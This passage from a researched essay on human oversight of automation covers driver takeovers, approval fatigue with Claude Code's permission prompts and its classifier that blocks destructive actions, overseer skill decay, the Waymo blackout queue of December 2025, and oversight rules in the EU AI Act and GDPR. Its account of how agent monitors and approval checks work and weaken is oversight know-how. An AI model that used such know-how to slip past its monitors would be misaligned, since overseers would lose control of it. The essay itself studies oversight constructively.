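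The researchers answered the objection about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios. This gave the test much more power to detect an effect, but they still found none. The objection about the questionnaire is harder to dismiss. Tao (2021), which also studied emergency procedures for nuclear plants, found that high automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness.

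The objection about the valve started a wider dispute over what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about people, and proposes a first classification of such failures. On a narrow definition, the benefits office's stale file is not an automation failure because the software did what its designers specified, though caseworkers would still have wrong decisions to find. But if every unwelcome surprise counts as a failure, researchers can learn little about the other kinds from an experiment on one.

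The two sets of results may not conflict. Wickens and colleagues accept that more automation could plausibly help people manage a fault elsewhere, as long as the automation keeps working. The nuclear crews had working software and a broken valve, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had lost the software they relied on to alert them to broken lines. An organisation therefore has to specify which part it expects to fail before it can predict how its staff will cope.

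The trade-off remains reasonably well supported for students doing laboratory tasks. It is unproven for experts in realistic conditions, and Wickens and colleagues call this an open question. The nuclear study doesn't show that experts are immune to the trade-off. Its crews met a similar fault in all four scenarios and may have come to expect it, whereas failures in well-run systems are rare and the first one is the hardest to catch.

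### Taking over a moving car

Under UN Regulation 157, a car normally waits at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop by itself. Slow drivers matter most in judging whether ten seconds is enough, so comparing it with the average driver's takeover time would be misleading.

Suppose that a car gives drivers ten seconds to take over, and that they take five seconds on average. If 95% of them take between 2.7 and 8.6 seconds, about one in 140 will need more than ten. If the average is still five seconds but 95% take between 1.3 and 13.5, about one in 14 will be late, ten times as many. (Both calculations assume that the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve.) These figures are invented and can't establish whether ten seconds is enough, but they illustrate why anyone defending that limit has to know how long the slowest drivers take in the conditions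 where the car will make the request.

If the transition period under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act were ten seconds, one driver in 14 in the second example would become legally responsible for the car before they had taken control of it.

The regulation's timeout protects drivers who respond late, but not those who take the steering before they know what is in the next lane. An experiment that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel would record this as a fast takeover, and would leave out much of the step in which drivers work out what is happening around them. It also has to measure how well they drive in the seconds that follow.

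*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws on decades of experience with airline pilots to propose training standards for drivers of partly automated cars. Pilots needed to know more about how the automation worked than the industry had first expected. Working with it sometimes strained their attention, and the distractions often came from the automation itself. Drivers may get only a handbook instead of the professional training pilots receive.

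### Approving what the machine proposes

When a person must approve a machine's proposals, the machine is still running and there may be no sign of a problem. The person has to find the occasional bad proposal among many good ones, which Gaube and colleagues call error detection.

Automation bias makes monitoring harder. People who use an imperfect decision aid tend to miss problems that it doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review that found this bias in experts too, and found that training and instructions had not prevented it. Seeing the machine's answer first also pulls people's own judgement towards it. For example, an officer who sees "refuse" next to a claimant's old salary is likely to look for reasons to refuse.

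Repeated approval requests make monitoring harder. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of the prompts. Another account of Anthropic's data, *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), gives a figure of 97% for individual commands.

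A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed actions would do harm. A careful user might reject all 20, along with 50 harmless actions they didn't want. That user would approve 93% of the actions. A user who rejected 70 actions at random would also approve 93%, but would probably stop only one or two of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each one stopped.

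Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, their rate of interrupting the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%, over roughly the same progression. Many users seem to be moving from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

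That could be an improvement if they use the attention they save to watch for serious errors. The figures don't measure whether they do. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the tool, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic's study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the change may come from people replacing the default settings with ones they prefer. A rise in interruptions may also mean that users change their minds more often.

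Someone who steps in must also do so in time. According to jc-aiwiki, the agent typically works for 45 seconds without interruption, which leaves little time to notice a mistake, understand it and stop it. An interruption after the agent has deleted a file may be too late. By January 2026, the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could keep watch.

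Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a different arrangement, which the company made the default on several of its plans in August 2026. A classifier, a separate automatic check, examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way to proceed. This spares people hundreds of routine prompts, and they may look harder at the few that remain. It also brings back Bainbridge's problem, because people see mostly unusual cases and have had less practice with ordinary ones.

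### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them, so the person starts to take shortcuts. In one interview study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers then got less practice at the work they were supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues add that if a company trains its models on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next model harder to check.

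The claim combines several kinds of harm. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but one who has lost a skill needs practice to get it back, and one who learned the job with an agent may never have had the skill. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish reviewers who defer to the machine, those who haven't followed the current situation and those whose competence has declined, and the evidence differs for each.

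The closest evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan describe a study at several centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also using an aid to do a task, not approving an agent's actions all day, so the study better supports the claim that lack of practice erodes skill than the claim that oversight itself does.

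The evidence for a wider decline in thinking is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at catching an agent's mistakes, so the training loop is still a hypothesis.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Users who interrupt more as they gain experience may already be adapting.

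Organisations may let staff skill decline even if they foresee the problem. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for staff practice and also uses an automatic checker. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation buys less practice. In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught in normal operation from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if the organisation had used the weaker checker.

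The better checker could still be the right choice. With those percentages, and assuming staff never improve during an outage, it catches more errors overall if it is out of action less than about 19% of the time. But errors during an outage may be worse than usual, or someone may time them to coincide with the outage. An organisation that cares about its worst outcomes therefore needs a minimum level of skill as well as a good average. Gan and Gan also show why promising to retrain people is not enough. If training takes four periods to work and 10% of skill fades in each period, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than its minimum. The model assumes these rates, and measuring them in a real workplace would take years of records.

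### Practice without the machine

The oldest remedy is to let people keep doing the work. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that was unrealistic. At one automated plant she knew of, operators would switch the process to manual on their own initiative, so managers had to be present at night to prevent it.

The best evidence comes from pilots. Gan and Gan summarise a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. This suggests that even experienced pilots need practice to maintain their skill, though pilots who seek out practice may differ in other ways. Another study found that pilots who rely on automation retain the control skills needed for manual flight better than the thinking skills. Drills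 should therefore make people diagnose faults as well as operate the controls.

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. To remain active, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Skill is harder to check than hours, and in 2016 US government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use and monitor automation also stay proficient at flying by hand.

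At the benefits office, caseworkers could decide 50 claims a week from payslips without seeing the software's answers. This would keep up the skill they need when the feed fails, and comparing their decisions with the eventual outcomes would give the office a current estimate of their error rate. People can't rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends training them in general strategies and giving them practice with problems that the trainer knows about but the trainees don't.

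### Judging first, planted errors and displays

Caseworkers can't be swayed by the software's decision if they record their own before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and to give auditors a record to examine. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The method also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Judging first is therefore better suited to high-stakes cases and random samples than to every claim. It also doesn't help if the caseworker and the software rely on the same outdated salary figure.

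A supervisor can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. An approval rate does not provide this count. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If it has 20, a reviewer who misses 10% of errors still has a 12% chance of catching them all, while one who misses 30% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Twenty is therefore enough to identify a poor reviewer but too few to confirm that someone is very good. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the office has to remove them before any payment goes out.

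Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. This objection applies most strongly to frequent, unannounced errors in a live system. If staff know that a few test cases are mixed in, catching an error gives them no reason to distrust the software. The remaining risk is that they learn to recognise the tests, in which case the results will overstate how well they catch real errors.

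Better displays address the noticing and understanding steps. An automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously instead of gradually. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the main task of human factors specialists is to specify how a display shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but still leads to trouble. For the benefits office, this could be as simple as printing the income figure's date next to it.

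The experimental support for displays is mixed. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that they changed the trade-off, though it had too few experiments to rule out an effect. More information isn't always better. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a machine's explanation of its answer can be wrong and can make people trust it more than they should. Showing the date of a salary figure is safer than showing an explanation, because it gives the caseworker a fact to check rather than another argument for the software's decision.

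None of these remedies will restore lost skill on the day a system fails, but staff can change how readily they query its work. In the example from Gan and Gan, the organisation whose staff caught only 21.5% of errors at the start of an outage would catch 50.6% if it let them query 20% of sound work instead of 5%. If caseworkers at the benefits office queried any refusal that looked slightly doubtful, they would catch more than twice as many errors but also hold up four times as many correct decisions.

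## How staffing limits intervention when many cases fail at once

Even a well-trained caseworker who readily questions the software can decide only one claim at a time. This limit hardly matters on an ordinary day, when few claims need a caseworker, but on the morning of the stale file every claim that depends on income needs one.

### Why requests arrive together

Suppose that 3,000 driverless cars each send an average of 0.8 requests for help an hour, or 2,400 in total, and that each car's requests are independent of the others'. The total would then exceed 2,600 in only about one hour every four years. A support centre that can answer 4,200 requests an hour would seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

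The total number of requests is steady only because the requests are independent. A power cut that darkens hundreds of traffic lights gives every car in the area the same problem within minutes. If each of the 3,000 cars then sends two requests an hour, the total rises to 6,000 an hour, an increase that operators could not have foreseen from years of records of normal days.

Staff can keep up only if

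requests per hour × handling time in hours < number of people answering

If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. Emergencies tend to increase the number of requests and also the time each one takes, since more of the cases are unfamiliar. Seventy people can answer 4,200 requests an hour at one minute each, but only 2,800 at 90 seconds each.

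Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a remote support centre whose work arrives in batches. They set staffing so that the chance of exceeding the centre's capacity stays below a target, which is a better basis than the average workload. In their main case, one car's request creates a batch because several people each respond to a different simulated version of the road ahead, but they note that disasters produce batches too. They find that batches strongly affect a centre's performance, and that a shared centre needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. That saving depends on cars needing help at different times, so it is largest on the days when the centre's staffing is least tested.

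Comparing staff-to-fleet ratios doesn't help much in judging whether staffing is adequate. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that the best ratio for remotely driven lorries depended on fleet size, operating hours and the required level of service. Demand varied over the working day even when nothing had broken. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how many vehicles need help at the same time.

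### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). The outage also knocked out many traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that its cars encountered some lights that were out from noon without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions where the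 lights were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo points out that this total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, in at least 63 instances by the count of the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could evidently handle most dark junctions, but the arrangement for handling doubtful ones failed.

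SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also give the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describe a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. Seven reports were of cars blocking public transport.

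The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The blackout also added to the workload of the people dealing with the cars. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and fire department calls were 58% above.

### Waymo's explanation and its critics

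Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo product director told city supervisors that cars notified of a blackout this way no longer need to consult remote assistance at dark lights.

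Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo told the supervisors it had not stopped immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for large fleets.

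In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses on where the cars stopped. A minimal risk condition is a stable state, such as being parked off the road, that reduces risk when a vehicle can't continue. Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, because it still depends on a person to rescue it. Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over if nobody answers their requests for help, but in December some waited at the junction.

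Smith also speculated that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Waymo says an exchange normally takes seconds. If each took ten seconds, 70 assistants could answer 25,200 requests an hour, so all 829 cars would have had to send one about every two minutes to overwhelm them. Unless the cars did, answers must have taken much longer than usual, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available, or the software distributed the work badly.

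Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time taken to answer them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo disclosed that number three weeks later. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the supervisors' hearing in March to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

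### Later stoppages

Robotaxis have stopped in large numbers several times since, but reports of these events don't describe a backlog of requests like December's.

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure (Caixin Global, 2026), so a shortage of remote staff doesn't seem to have caused it. But passengers still needed human help, and one told a reporter quoted by ForkLog that she took 30 minutes to reach a customer representative.

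In San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews towed them away. On 18 November, Waymo cars blocked traffic on flooded streets and the company paused its Bay Area service. Neither event involved a widespread failure of traffic lights, so they don't show whether the blackout message would prevent a repeat of December.

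### Seventy agents and 6,000 requests

The following example uses Waymo's February figures, but the demand is invented. Suppose 70 agents take one minute per request and a blackout produces 6,000 requests an hour across the fleet of 3,000. The agents answer 4,200 in the first hour, leaving 1,800 waiting. A request that arrives then waits about 26 minutes (1,800 ÷ 4,200 of an hour) for the agents to answer those ahead of it. If the surge continues, the wait after two hours is 51 minutes. If it ends after one hour and demand returns to 2,400 requests an hour, the agents need another hour to clear the backlog.

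This calculation suits insurance claims or card payments, because new cases keep arriving while old ones wait. It overstates the queue for cars, because a car waiting at one junction can't reach the next and send another request. If each moving car sends two requests an hour, the queue stops growing once only 2,100 cars are still moving, because they send the 4,200 requests an hour that the agents can answer. The other 900 are waiting, for about 13 minutes each.

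In that state the agents are fully occupied, and the queue is stable because 30% of the fleet, or 900 cars, is standing still. A manager who watched only the agents' workload and the queue might think the centre was coping. Requiring a person to approve each crossing, without enough people to do it, has the same effect as ordering part of the fleet to halt wherever it happens to be, even though nobody decided to stop those cars or chose where they would stop.

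The benefits office would face the same problem if it held every claim until a caseworker approved it. Twenty caseworkers taking ten minutes per claim could decide 960 of the 6,000 claims between six in the morning and two in the afternoon. The other 84% of claimants would not be paid that day.

### What each response costs

An organisation can reduce the number of requests, change their order, add staff or do without an answer. The table shows the effect of each option on the 6,000 hourly requests, using the simpler calculation and more invented figures.

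| Response | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the cars decide more | If they refer 40% fewer cases, 3,600 requests an hour remain | 2,400 decisions an hour go unchecked |
| Give one answer for all similar cases | If 5,000 requests concern dark lights, 1,000 remain | A wrong answer affects every car |
| Rank cases by harm | 600 urgent requests an hour get prompt answers | After an hour, new routine requests wait 30 minutes instead of 26 |
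| Reduce intake | With 40% fewer cars on the road, about 3,600 requests remain | Fewer journeys, perhaps when people need them most |
| Keep reserve staff | With more than 30 extra agents, the centre keeps up | The reserve is idle for almost the whole year |
| Stop safely | Parked cars need no immediate answer | No service, and possibly staff to restart or collect the cars |

Letting the cars decide more can be right during a surge even if it would be wrong on a normal day. Under the earlier rule for referring cases, delay counts against human review, and a 26-minute queue delays every case. The risk is that people then check fewer of the software's decisions, some of which may be wrong. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after software errors led some to enter closed freeway lanes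 and some to fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Cases that look similar may not share one answer. During the December blackout, police officers used hand signals to direct traffic at some junctions, where an instruction to treat dark lights as four-way stops would have been wrong. No evidence links Waymo's blackout message to the recall, but any message like it has to state the exceptions, because one careless sentence could cause the same error in hundreds of cars.

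Ranking cases by harm requires information that the cars may not have. A car waiting at a junction may not register that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it. Dispatchers in San Francisco had this information, but they were on hold on the hotline. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a system for prioritising problems. That system will work much better if hotline reports can move a car up the queue.

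Reducing intake works best early. In the example, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute, so a company that acts after ten minutes has 300 to clear. One that acts after 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took from the surge to the suspension, has 1,650. Even after a suspension, cars heading for a depot have to cross dark junctions. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The November storm, unlike a substation fire, could be forecast, and Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the flood, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That didn't prevent every stoppage, but it left fewer cars to get stuck.

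Reserve staff are expensive if they wait on duty. Keeping thirty extra agents on duty around the clock would take 262,800 hours of work a year, and only 300 of those hours would be needed if surges totaled ten hours. Reserves who have other jobs or are on call at home would cost less. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood urged Waymo to expand its staff and "flex to a much larger workforce" in emergencies. But if the extra agents take 45 minutes to log in, 1,350 requests will be waiting when they start. They will also need recent practice, and they can't help if the blackout disables the mobile network, a possibility that Smith raises.

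A safe stop is the only response that works without staff or communications at the time, provided that the car can find a suitable place by itself. It therefore makes sense as the fallback when the other responses time out. In a blackout, a company could send one answer for all ordinary junctions where the traffic lights are out, keep its agents for unusual junctions, and have any car that has waited two minutes leave the traffic lane and park if it can do so safely. Some cars, perhaps most in heavy traffic, would find no space, so the company would still need crews to move them.

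### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a documented fallback is not a control unless the organisation has also resourced it. Financial firms, the subject of the paper, often cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm has staffed the human process, if those people can still do the work without the AI, and if they practise it often enough. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and says the firm should treat the AI as irreplaceable.

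One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first enquiries. The firm has a real fallback as long as its contact centre can handle the whole load. If it then cuts the centre's staff because the assistant is working well, it loses the fallback even though its plan hasn't changed. In another example, a bank replaces fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine learning model and scraps the rules, so it has nothing to return to.

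The queue calculation supports the central claim, since a process that needs 100 people and has 70 can't work as documented. But Shelby's division of fallbacks into real and fictional is too sharp, because whether a fallback is real depends on the load. Manual entry at NATS could not replace the flight-plan software, but it was valuable for flights already in the air. Waymo's remote assistants were on duty and answered requests every day, so they seem to pass all three of Shelby's tests, yet they fell behind when many requests arrived at once. An organisation should therefore record how many cases an hour it can handle, for how long, and which cases come first.

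Shelby's framework could include such numbers. It builds on the "impact tolerance" that UK regulators already require firms to set, meaning the most disruption to an important service that a firm decides it can tolerate. The paper gives stylised examples but no data on how many firms have fictional fallbacks, and Shelby acknowledges that the classification is still qualitative.

Shelby recommends testing fallbacks by using them, but a small test can miss a staffing shortage. Suppose a contact centre receives 2,000 enquiries an hour. An automated assistant handles 1,800, and 30 staff handle the other 200. Each enquiry takes them six minutes, so they can handle 300 an hour. If the firm tests its fallback by diverting 5% of the assistant's enquiries, the staff receive 290 and pass. If the assistant fails completely, they receive 2,000 and leave 1,700 unanswered in the first hour. A small trial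 is a good way to measure handling time, but the firm then has to multiply that time by the full load.

A firm can't use multiplication to find bottlenecks that appear only under heavy load, such as a limit on simultaneous logins or a hotline that shares staff with the main queue. To find those, it could send its staff a burst of simulated cases at the volume of a complete failure, mixed with a few urgent ones, and measure how long the urgent cases wait. It could also call in its reserve staff without warning and time how long they take to start work. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, along with tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road. A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't reveal a 53-minute wait because everyone at the table gets an answer at once.

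The bank in Shelby's other example could keep running the old rules alongside the new model without letting them block anything. This would show whether the rules still work and how much review they would require. If the model flags 400 payments a day and the old rules flag 2,000, a team that can review 500 will fall 1,500 behind on the first day of the fallback, even if the backup software works as intended.

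## What laws and official rules require of human oversight

Laws on human oversight mostly require that someone monitor the system, that someone be able to intervene, that a person make the decision, or that the machine stop. An organisation can comply with the second requirement by installing a stop button that nobody ever presses, but that would not satisfy the third. These laws rarely specify how many people a fallback needs or require an organisation to rehearse it under full load.

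The table sorts seven provisions by these demands. Articles 14, 15 and 26 are from the EU's AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers software that doesn't use AI, and so do the articles that replaced it in the UK. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on weapons cover systems that can act faster than people.

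| Rule | Someone monitors | Someone can intervene | Someone decides | The machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to | Yes | Only for remote biometric identification | When a person tells it to |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | No | Optional, as part of a fail-safe plan |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Overseers must have authority | No | The organisation must suspend a risky system |
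| GDPR, Article 22 | No | On request, where an exception allows automation | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No | On request | Mainly for decisions that use sensitive data | No |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Yes | For restarts and exceptions | Yes, at set limits |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon | "Appropriate" human judgement | It stops or consults the operator if it can't keep within its limits |

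UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to stop if the driver doesn't respond, while the UK's Automated Vehicles Act mainly settles who is legally responsible.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

Nobody has to comply with the AI Act's three provisions yet. They apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the provisions through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

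The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that develops a high-risk system, the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses the system, the deployer, must receive it in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
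- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't oblige an overseer to use any of these abilities at a particular time. Awareness of over-reliance is probably the least useful of them, given the evidence that training and instructions have not prevented automation bias. The article also doesn't define "safe state". For a trading program, that could mean having no open orders, but a benefits system has no equally harmless way to halt.

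Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, even when nobody is available to do so.

A second check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both confirm only 1%. If they look at the same blurred picture beside the same machine score, they could both confirm close to 10%. The EDPS distinguishes between sequential checks, in which a second person reviews the first person's decision, and parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checks prevent the first judgement from influencing the second, though the machine may still influence both people.

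EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the safeguard from some of the people who most need it.

### Who must act in a fallback

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act together don't settle who must act when a high-risk system switches to a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this but doesn't specify who must take them. Redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", is one permitted way to achieve robustness. A backup is therefore optional, and the article doesn't assign anyone to start it, check that it works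 or approve the return to normal operation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

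The duty to suspend falls on the organisation as a whole. The Act therefore covers only two of the five fallback roles, the watcher and, in part, the authoriser, who decides whether the service may continue. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act does not require it to make a particular person responsible for deciding the waiting cases, repairing the system or leading the response. Suspending use stops the AI, but people still need a decision on their loan or benefits.

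One reason to leave this open is that the Act covers medical devices, hiring software and critical infrastructure, and one division of roles would not suit them all. Article 14 also lets the provider fill some of the gap by specifying oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could instruct a benefits office to hold the affected claims and call the duty manager if the income data are more than three days old. But the three articles don't clearly require that much detail, and a provider may not know who is on duty at a given hour.

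The Act may not cover the imagined benefits office, even if the office were in the EU. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, and a program that compares an income with a threshold probably falls under that exclusion. If an AI system fails over to a separate program of fixed rules, the Act may also not cover that program while people are depending on it.

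### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

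On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a machine calculate a score and a person sign the result. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed only the score and an outline of its method, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

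The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted, applicants would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

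The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with a system doesn't by itself show that people relied on it. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but officers may have reached the same view on their own. Comparing similar people with different scores is more informative. If a bank accepts 90% of applicants with good scores and 5% of otherwise similar applicants with bad ones, the score largely determines the decision, even if a person signs the letter. If a fault then corrupts the scores, that person's approval gives applicants hardly any protection.

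The rule could change. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

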